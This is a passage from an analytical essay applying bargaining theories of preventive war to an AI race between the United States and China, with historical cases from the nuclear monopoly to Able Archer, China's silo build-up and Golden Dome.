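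Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. European leaders in 1914 thought such advantages were very large, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that summer. He thought it more plausible that these advantages leave fewer acceptable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous. He also noted that Powell had denied Schelling's spiral of fear could develop between rational opponents.

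The models are less useful for explaining wars that rising states start. According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018), Fearon's and Powell's models predict that a rising state will keep the peace while it grows, but Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they entered the Second World War. Commitment problems are therefore at most one of the causes of war. A government that assumed only its declining rivals might attack would overlook some of the most important wars of the last century.

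### Showing a weapon or hiding it

A state with a new weapon can influence what its rivals believe by revealing the weapon or keeping it secret. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long examined this choice for "clandestine capabilities", military assets that depend on secrecy to work. An example might be a way of tracking submarines that would stop working if their crews learned about it. Revealing such a capability lets rivals look for countermeasures, but a state gains no political advantage from it while it stays secret.

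Earlier researchers mostly thought that states had little reason to reveal these capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* qualifies that view for long peacetime rivalries, in which a state may want to influence its competitor for decades without fighting. Green and Long found that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Under these conditions, the state loses less by revealing the capability. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, considered the further risk that the technology may spread.

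A state may also reveal something to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a partial disclosure can provoke competitors into spending money on defences against a capability they do not fully understand. A War on the Rocks article counts the unveiling of America's F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successes of this approach against the Soviet Union. But a state that tries this is relying on its rival to respond by spending. In the worked example, a laggard that could not afford the defences might attack instead.

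In the model, the effect of showing a weapon depends on whether it has already been deployed. If it has, the laggard's odds of winning have already fallen and it has nothing to gain by rushing to war. Showing the weapon can persuade it to make concessions without a war. Showing a prototype is more dangerous, because the laggard learns that it will soon be weaker but is not yet.

Keeping a weapon secret until it is ready can also cause a war, because a rival that underestimates its opponent may refuse to compromise. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought that Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and Fearon argued that Russian leaders might have made concessions if they had known how strong Japan was.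 But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan's plan less likely to work. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

Secrecy may not reassure a rival, either. A government that knows its competitor hides its best weapons may suspect a breakthrough without seeing any sign of one, and in the worked example a 28 per cent suspicion is enough.

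Better information does not always make war less likely. Powell points out that Britain grew more certain about Hitler's aims after Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in 1939. This made British leaders more willing to fight, because they decided that they could not satisfy him. Similarly, an honest display may correct a rival's exaggerated fears, but it will confirm accurate ones.

### Advanced AI as a sudden shift

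Some writers expect advanced AI to change the balance of power faster than any earlier technology. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, and superintelligence as one that is far more capable. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) discuss what an AGI race between the United States and China might lead to. Several of them respond to five security problems listed by the RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. The first is the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons" that would give one country a large advantage over all others.

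Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used a series of games to model the AI rivalry between the United States and China. In the simplest game, the two countries would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but the expected outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding wonder weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike made the rivalry less stable. Repeating the game also made matters worse, although repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation became possible when Root added dangers to both countries, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These results depend on the payoffs Root chose, and nobody knows how much a lead in AI would be worth. They are therefore better evidence about what would make a race dangerous than about how likely a war is.

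#### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) considered what might happen if the United States got far ahead. Other governments might fear that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could secure whatever outcomes it wanted and keep that position indefinitely. In the worst case, they might expect it to end their existence as independent states, which Patell and Guest call trampling. Patell and Guest are not at all sure that such an advantage is possible, but argue that a rival might attack because it thought one was possible.

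An American promise not to trample anyone would face Fearon's commitment problem in an extreme form. Patell and Guest divide the difficulty into two parts. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty for breaking a promise that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. For example, a country that had publicly promised restraint might care about its reputation now, but much less if it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The "type shift problem" is that the country's intentions may change, either because new leaders take office or because the same leaders become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

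The second part goes beyond Fearon's model, in which motives stay the same and everybody knows them. It makes reassurance harder, because a rival that is quite sure of a president's good intentions may still worry about the next president's.

Uncertainty makes the task easier in other ways. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one for conquest. It may also expect to catch up later. Patell and Guest infer that the United States would not have to reassure its rivals completely, only enough that they would not attack. This inference is reasonable and fits the worked example, where the laggard keeps the peace as long as it puts the probability of the shift below 28 per cent. But nobody knows what that threshold is for a real government.

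#### Sabotage instead of war

A country that has fallen behind might be able to stop its rival without a full-scale war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using the threat of such action as a deterrent. If any country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects, first by cyberattack and in the extreme case by striking its data centres. Each country would expect this and so would not try.

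The worked example helps explain the appeal of sabotage. Preventing the drop to 0.3 would raise the value of peace from 3.6 to 5.4, a gain of 1.8. Even an attempt with a 50% chance of success would be worth 0.9, far more than a cheap cyberattack would cost. The threat of sabotage is therefore believable, but it deters the leading country only if that country thinks the attack would work, and it keeps the peace only if that country does not hit back hard.

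Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are unsure that cyberattacks could sabotage a rival's AI projects. Bombs would be more reliable against a data centre, but the two countries leading in AI both have nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that sabotage is also hard to deter. If the leading country threatened to damage the laggard's AI projects in return, the laggard might welcome the exchange, since it would lose less than its rival. The laggard might also hope that nobody could prove it was responsible.

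The threat of sabotage could therefore hold back the leading country but would do little to restrain the one behind. Mueller adds that the leading country might also attack, to stop others from catching up. He lists possible targets ranging from chip factories and power lines to researchers. Killing a few engineers or corrupting some software would be far less likely than a missile strike to cause a nuclear war, but it could start a series of reprisals that neither government had planned.

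#### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

In Patell and Guest's survey of the literature, Hendrycks and his co-authors consider preventive conflict most likely, while a group led by Zachary Burdette of RAND considers it least likely. A forum post, *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem.

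Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training a computer program. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a government might take that risk again if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating rate.

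The comparison with Cuba is useful but imperfect. American leaders could see the missiles in photographs, and the Soviet Union could remove them. As Rendall and colleagues say, AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles. A government would find it harder to be sure that there was a threat and to verify that an ultimatum had removed it.

They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Powell's work helps explain why such a place is hard to bargain over. Concessions need not cause a war if each changes the balance of power only slightly, because the two sides can keep adjusting. But if a single concession would sharply improve one state's military prospects, the other may fight rather than make it. Control of the most advanced chip factories could be such a concession, although a war might destroy the factories.

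The three risks in the paper's title are war, a country losing the race, and humanity losing control of the AI. If governments took the last risk seriously, a country that was behind would envy the leader less but might have a further reason to attack, because a rival's reckless project could endanger it even if the rival had no hostile intentions.

### How nuclear weapons limit the advantage

The laggard in the worked example goes to war because war does little damage. Suppose nuclear retaliation raises the damage to each side from 0.1 to 6. Fighting in the first period is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 to the laggard. Peace would be worth at least 0, even if the rising state eventually took every prize, so the laggard never chooses war, however far its odds of winning fall.

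Fearon made a similar argument about AI in his chapter of the RAND collection, thirty years after his original article. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may win if it cares more about what is at stake. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 per cent of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and it would remain so even if AI made the United States several times richer.

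Fearon argues that AI could undo this only by making possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. As Horowitz noted, mobile launchers and submarines are hard to find and destroy. Fearon adds bombers and hidden stores of weapons, and points out that a first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right and that nobody could rehearse it. The intended victim could also make a strike harder by deploying decoys, choosing its movements at random, or cutting its command computers off from outside networks. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

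A perfect missile defence would also fail to stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. A threatened state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory or hide them near its ports. These measures would preserve deterrence, but they would be dangerous because a bomb already in a harbour could explode without warning. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore a secure ability to retaliate could bring new risks.

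Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked the same question in *Foreign Affairs* and later discussed it with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that produces a podcast. The fear, as their interviewer Luisa Rodriguez summarises it, is that AI might locate and destroy all of an adversary's nuclear weapons. But an attacker that missed a single submarine could still lose several cities. Patell and Guest cite the *Foreign Affairs* article to support the view that a decisive advantage would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

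Pimpale (2026) takes the opposing view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large lead in AI could weaken the deterrence that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. He points out that military planners have long considered using a nuclear first strike to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues object more generally to Fearon's doubts about superintelligence. They argue that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, since viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine.

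The case for nuclear deterrence is stronger for any capability that people can describe in advance, because they can also describe countermeasures. It is especially persuasive about the attacker, because a leader who cannot test a disarming strike would have to be reckless to order one. But the state that is behind cannot test the strike either, and its fear of a first strike may exceed its rival's confidence in carrying one out.

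That fear can bring the motive for war back into the example. With nuclear weapons on both sides, the worst peace was worth 0, because the laggard could lose every prize but would survive. Suppose it now fears that AI will let its rival destroy it, an outcome it values at −20, and that it expects 5 from a peace in which this does not happen. War now is still worth −1. If *r* is the probability of destruction, it attacks when:

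**5(1 − r) − 20r < −1**

The answer is any probability above 24 per cent, assuming that an attack now would remove the danger and that the laggard has no better way to protect itself. Both assumptions are doubtful. Building more submarines or hiding more launchers would usually be safer for the laggard than starting a nuclear war, if it had time.

### Slow advantages and sceptical leaders

There may well be time. Fearon expects delays before armed forces can use an AI system's ideas, because factories have to produce the new equipment and forces have to learn to use it. He adds that organisations must also settle thousands of practical disputes, which cleverness alone cannot do. Mueller assumed that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and that armies and economies would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. Others expect much faster progress. In the same collection, AI policy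 researcher Miles Brundage forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer. But a system that can do such work could still take years to change the outcome of a war.

In the model, a military advantage that arrives gradually gives the laggard no reason to attack, because its rival can compensate it as its position declines. This holds even if the laggard learns of the decline suddenly, for example, if a demonstration convinces it in a single day that its odds will fall by 0.02 in every period. A sudden change in the perceived balance causes a preventive war in these models only if the laggard also expects the shift itself to be fast. This result depends on the rising state actually offering compensation, and leaders who feel humiliated or misjudge the pace of the shift may not wait for it.

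Leaders may also not believe the shift will happen. Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of war even if it makes other dangers worse. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies make the breakthrough and then adopt it more effectively themselves. A government with that plan would spy on its rival's laboratories and have little reason to bomb them. Leaders could easily lose this scepticism, though. President Trump has already declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may have meant mainly commerce and prestige, but a rival government has to decide how literally to take him.

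Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments do not know what their rivals have, and she suggests that faster and more open progress could make miscalculation less likely. Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety and a state that expects to lose its deterrent may feel it must strike first. Their concerns correspond to Fearon's two causes of war, since uncertainty leads to misjudgement, as it did between Russia and Japan, and speed makes it harder for a rising state to compensate its rival. Moving faster would reduce the danger of misjudgement only if governments also let each other see what they were doing, and a race gives them strong reasons for secrecy.

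## How states have reacted to rivals' new weapons

Several times since 1945, governments have faced a rival's new weapon that seemed to change the balance of power suddenly, and their reactions offer a test of the models. Historians usually know what those governments did, but they often disagree about what the leaders believed, even where archives are open.

### The American nuclear monopoly

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union had already fallen behind, so attacking the United States would have gained it nothing. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a committee to build a Soviet bomb. He also kept a large army in central and eastern Europe, where it could threaten America's allies if the United States attacked. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, ending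 the American monopoly.

The United States had the stronger motive for preventive war, because it expected to lose its advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking before that happened, and for a while the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured at least threatening an attack. Some officials still raised the idea after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and President Truman's administration disowned him. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear sites in a week.

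Officials also considered preventive war in secret. In April 1950 NSC-68, a review of American strategy, rejected it. The review argued that many Americans would find such a war repugnant, that bombing was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet troops could be expected to overrun much of western Europe. It left room for a pre-emptive strike, however, by calling for American forces to be able to attack before a Soviet blow landed, if possible. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

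The small size of the US arsenal helps explain this restraint. According to declassified figures, the United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It had about 300 by 1950, but by then the Soviet Union could build its own. There may never have been a moment when a preventive war looked likely to be decisive without heavy losses.

American leaders also misjudged how long their advantage would last. The CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so any plan to act before the monopoly ended would have relied on a date about four years too late. The agency repeated this estimate three weeks after the Soviet test, although American and British weather aircraft had by then collected radioactive particles from the explosion. Even then, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior officials refused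 to believe that the monopoly had ended until they saw more evidence. Truman announced the Soviet test in September 1949 and ordered work on a hydrogen bomb four months later.

The monopoly is evidence against the simplest version of the preventive-war argument, in which a state always attacks if it expects to become weaker relative to a rival. It is weaker evidence about how a government would act if it could win quickly and knew how long its advantage would last.

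### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit using a version of the R-7, a rocket it had tested as an intercontinental missile that August. The launch showed that the Soviet Union could build a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States, but not how many missiles it would deploy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the worst guesses by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

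American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, after the first satellite photographs of Soviet territory, they lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States already had several dozen, as well as its first missile submarines, so the missile gap was in its favour.

By 1961 the United States had spent four years reacting to an imagined missile gap with the Soviet Union. Three days before Sputnik's launch in 1957, Strategic Air Command had begun keeping some bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and by 1960 it kept about a third of them ready. The navy brought forward its Polaris missile submarine by several years and sent the first one on patrol in November 1960. John F. Kennedy campaigned that year on closing the gap. Weeks after he took office, his defence secretary,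 Robert McNamara, told reporters that it did not exist, but the administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Some of these reactions made the United States safer, such as Polaris, which gave it a second-strike capability that did not depend on quick decisions. Others created new dangers. In October 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland detected the rising Moon and gave a false alarm of a missile attack. Strategic Air Command's nuclear-armed air patrols continued until crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material.

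The United States also sent medium-range missiles to Britain, Italy and Turkey. Khrushchev resented the ones in Turkey, which stood at unprotected sites close to the Soviet Union. In October 1961 a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Seven months later Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to improve the nuclear balance and how much he wanted to protect Cuba or gain leverage over Berlin. If the balance mattered most, correcting a false belief about Soviet strength helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, because Khrushchev could no longer bluff and looked for a quick substitute.

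Neither side started a preventive war over the gap. Americans who feared it thought their country was falling behind, like the laggard in the worked example, but the United States could afford to build more weapons to catch up. It also had far more bombers than the Soviet Union throughout, so the fear was about what might happen in a few years.

### Pershing II and the fear of a short-warning strike

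NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 cruise missiles across western Europe, mainly to counter the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles. The first Pershings arrived in November 1983. They were accurate to within a few tens of metres, and Soviet leaders feared that NATO could use them to destroy command posts before anyone in Moscow could respond.

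In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers abroad that a missile from the United States would leave about 20 minutes to react. It put the Pershing II's flight time to distant targets in the Soviet Union at four to six minutes, which was too low. Moscow was about 2,000 km from the Pershing base at Mutlangen, beyond the missile's declared range of 1,800 km. By the simple formula for an efficient ballistic path, a flight of 1,800 km takes about ten minutes. A six-minute flight covers only about 600 km, and no part of the Soviet Union was that close to Mutlangen. On a low path, Gronlund and Wright's Trident would cover a distance similar to the Pershing's full range in about seven minutes, so Soviet officers had grounds for concern even if they exaggerated.

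The Soviet reaction began long before the missiles arrived. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced an intelligence programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad watched for signs of preparation for war, such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual drives to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said many of his colleagues doubted an attack was coming but reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could therefore mistake reports prompted by its own fears for new evidence of an attack.

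The KGB also used a computer model to compare overall Soviet and American power. According to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Soviet experts considered 60 adequate for their own country and 40 dangerously low, and by 1984 the Soviet score had dropped to 45. Few governments have recorded their view of the balance of power so precisely, but nobody outside the KGB knows how much its leaders relied on the score.

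#### Able Archer 83

NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after the satellite alarm that Petrov judged false. Staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, using new message formats. Soviet commanders put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the chief of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity but recommended against raising the American alert level, and the exercise ended on schedule.

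American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and that much of the public alarm was propaganda against the new missiles. But in 1990 the advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, makes the sceptical case using archives in the former Eastern bloc.

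The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different people. Soviet commanders did put some aircraft on higher alert, but the evidence that the top leaders expected an attack is weak. An alert may be a routine precaution during a rival's exercise, but it can still be dangerous if the rival responds to it. Perroots did not know how frightened the Soviet leaders were, so it was partly luck that his restraint turned out well.

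When the first Pershings arrived later that month, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, announced that he would send shorter-range missiles to East Germany and Czechoslovakia and put weapons at sea closer to the United States. These deployments would reduce NATO's warning time, as the Pershings had reduced the Soviet Union's.

### What Chinese researchers write about American AI

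In November 2026 the New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley of more than 100 recent studies on military AI and nuclear weapons by Chinese civilian and military researchers. Buckley also interviewed experts and former American officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles before China could retaliate.

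The review's best-known claim comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that the United States could use AI and other technologies to cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a summary on the Taiwanese news site udn, describes this as hypothetical, and the French technology site Clubic specifies that it concerns the American process. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan instead presents the figure as the time available for decisions in nuclear crises generally, and links it to a choice for Chinese leaders between launching on warning and losing their arsenal. That is a different claim, because how quickly Americans decide does not determine how long a missile takes to reach China.

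Ninety seconds is also hard to reconcile with Blair's timetable, in which ten minutes pass before the president starts to deliberate. A president who decided in 90 seconds would have to do so with almost no advice, or have made up their mind beforehand.

The underlying fear makes more sense if the United States strikes first. Suppose American sensors spot a mobile launcher and then lose sight of it, and a submarine-launched missile takes 12.5 minutes to arrive. The launcher drives at 40 km per hour. The table shows how far it could get on open ground before the warhead lands.

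| Time from sighting to firing | Total time | Distance the launcher could travel | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 42.5 min | 28 km | About 2,500 sq km |
| 90 seconds | 14 min | 9 km | About 270 sq km |

Faster processing would shrink the area to about a ninth of its size, although an attacker would probably still need several warheads to cover it. Continuous tracking would shrink it further. A president could authorise a planned attack hours in advance and leave the timing to commanders, so the first line need not delay it. The launcher's survival would then depend on how quickly sensors, software and missile crews can act together. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China fears the United States could strike any weapon as soon as it left hiding or began to move.

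La Nouvelle Tribune, a news site in Benin, notes that the review does not show that AI can already find hidden or mobile Chinese missiles and includes no official statement from Beijing. The review is good evidence that many Chinese specialists worry about the survival of the country's second-strike capability, but much weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping and his closest advisers believe.

#### Why published writings can mislead

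Cheng (2025) cautions in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* that Chinese military textbooks neither bind the leadership nor necessarily reflect its views. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, doubts that experts have much influence under Xi's centralised rule. Some texts may be intended to deter foreigners. For example, a Chinese military book from 2004 discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear threats in response to certain conventional attacks, and the analyst Gregory Kulacki thinks this may be a bluff. However, the government restricts writing about nuclear weapons, so Cheng suggests that its leaders at least tolerate what researchers publish.

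Researchers may also stress a threat to win attention and funding. Tracy and Wright saw the same motive at the Pentagon. Officers who write what their superiors want to read may produce a large, consistent literature that proves little, as RYAN did in secret.

Leaders' private statements sometimes differ from their public ones. According to Do Rzeczy's *Chiny budują swój arsenał nuklearny. W tle wojna na Ukrainie*, a Polish summary of earlier New York Times reporting, Xi said little about nuclear weapons in public, but less than three weeks after taking power he privately told the generals in charge of them that China must prepare for a possible nuclear confrontation with a powerful adversary.

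### China's silos and its early-warning system

A government's spending is usually better evidence of its fears than its journals are. For decades China kept a small nuclear force and accepted that it would retaliate only after an attack. Most of its warheads were in a central store near Baoji, sometimes hundreds of miles from the missiles, according to *CMPR 2024 thoughts* (2024), a post on the specialist blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle. In a crisis, soldiers would have had to truck the warheads to the missile bases, where an attacker might have hit the warheads and missiles together.

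*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. Since March 2020 China has been building 320 silos in three desert fields, with 120 at Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. The fields are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 km into the Pacific.

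China is still far from matching the United States in deployed nuclear warheads. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts about 34 Chinese warheads as deployed, compared with roughly 1,800 American ones. The institute estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year to reach the Pentagon's forecast of 1,000 by 2030.

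#### How much warning China would have

The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese texts call "early warning counterstrike". According to its December 2025 report, as summarised by Erickson (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. The 90 seconds in the New York Times review is a separate figure for how fast the researchers imagined Americans might decide.

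If the Pentagon's figures are right, a Chinese command centre would hear of an attack about as soon as an American one does in Blair's timetable. It would then have at least 23 minutes left of a missile's 27-minute flight from the United States. If a submarine fired the missile from 1,850 km away, about eight and a half minutes would remain. In that time, officers would have to assess the warning, reach Xi, obtain an order and launch. Cheng quotes Hans Kristensen's view that such a posture would allow only a couple of minutes for deliberation.

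The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026) repeats the Pentagon's detection times and adds that China probably launched two more warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues cite a likely total of five, while Cheng counts three. China has never confirmed that any of them is for missile warning.

Chinese forces have also practised launching quickly. In a 2021 exercise, instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander ordered a launch on the spot instead of the usual evacuation. Reports of the drill do not say whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

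Kristensen and colleagues doubt that this evidence proves a formal change in China's policy. China may want to be able to disperse its forces and launch them quickly in a crisis without planning to launch on warning. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting a launch-on-warning posture. Kristensen and colleagues think China still keeps nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos, but they found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. The Washington Times (2026) reports that General Adams, an American defence intelligence chief, told Congress that China was deploying nuclear missiles at higher readiness than before. China seems to be moving towards faster launch, but how far it has gone is uncertain.

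American forecasts of China's arsenal have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues warn that official estimates can reflect worst-case thinking, and that analysts sometimes repeat each other's figures until the figures look independently confirmed. The missile gap began with similar estimates, although this time photographs show that the silos exist.

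#### False data and false alarms

China now has the satellites and radars it needs to check an alarm with two types of sensor. But Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably lacks a firm rule requiring two separate confirmations.

Chinese engineers have focused on combining data from many sensors into one assessment, often with machine learning. This can reduce noise and save time, but officers may no longer see what each sensor reported. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical publications on AI, whose writers worried mainly about failing to detect an attack. More recently, a Chinese institution praised a Rocket Force researcher for removing security steps that slowed command.

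Other Chinese writers see the danger. One, writing in the military's newspaper in 2021, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. According to Clubic, two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions all the way up the chain of command. The Bulgarian site Actualno adds that some researchers fear automation bias, meaning that commanders would trust automated assessments too much in a crisis.

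Richter and Tom accept that secrecy makes high confidence impossible, because China may have strict but unpublished confirmation rules. But their evidence shows that many Chinese specialists would rather have a technical solution than a rule that would use up minutes, and that some expect AI to give leaders more time.

#### Did fear of AI cause the build-up?

AI probably did not drive China's nuclear expansion at first. Xi began expanding the force about a decade ago, and China was building the silos in 2020, before most of the recent advances in AI. AI has since added to Chinese experts' existing fears. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they already feared attacks on their nuclear forces by what they call "non-nuclear strategic weapons", and American missile defences had worried them for years.

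In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s the size of China's nuclear force has depended on whom its leaders saw as the main adversary. On this view, the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 because China now measures it against the United States. Cheng lists other explanations, including a wish for great-power status, preparations for a conflict over Taiwan, and a political system in which few people can question Xi's decisions. The silos are consistent with a search for forces that could survive an attack, but they would also help a state that wanted more freedom to fight a conventional war. In November 2025 the government repeated that it keeps its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security", but did not say how large that minimum is (Liang, 2026, Arms Control Association).

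### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole United States. That May he presented a design called Golden Dome, which he expected to cost $175 billion and to be ready before he left office. It would include interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles soon after launch. Earlier American defences had few interceptors, and officials described them as protection against small attacks from countries such as North Korea.

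Russia and China objected to the planned US missile shield before any of its interceptors were in orbit. In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, they called the project deeply destabilising and criticised the plan to put weapons in space. After Trump presented the design, China's foreign ministry said the shield had strong offensive implications. The Kremlin's first response was milder. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the shield a matter for the United States and suggested it might lead to renewed talks on nuclear stability. The Russian foreign ministry later criticised it more sharply.

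Missile defence can look offensive because it might only have to stop the warheads that survive a first strike. Suppose China had 400 warheads that could reach the United States. A defence that could intercept 30 would make little difference if China fired them all. But if an American first strike had destroyed 90 per cent of them, 40 would be left, and only ten would get through. With better AI-supported targeting, the first strike might destroy 95 per cent, and the defence could then stop all 20 that remained. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the Times that China had to consider this combination of AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence.

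These numbers hold only if interceptors work every time, and none do. China can also respond by building more warheads and decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Song Minghang, a Chinese student whom Cheng cites, judged that American missile defences would stop most of a Chinese first strike, and therefore argued that China should keep its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

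Russia's earlier reaction to missile defence shows how slowly such a contest can develop. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Sixteen years later, President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon underwater drone as ways around American defences. He announced new tests of both in October 2025, during the debate about Golden Dome, but Russia had been developing them long before Trump proposed it.

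### An attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used small drones to attack long-range bombers at four Russian air bases. Its agents had hidden the drones in lorries parked near the bases, one of which is in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed roughly ten of those. Russia was using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they are also part of its nuclear force.

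The drones gave almost no warning, and the attack came close to what Altmann and Sauer feared, in which cheap drones damage nuclear forces. The nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 allows a nuclear response to attacks on important military sites if they would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate. It was unclear whether the attack met these conditions.

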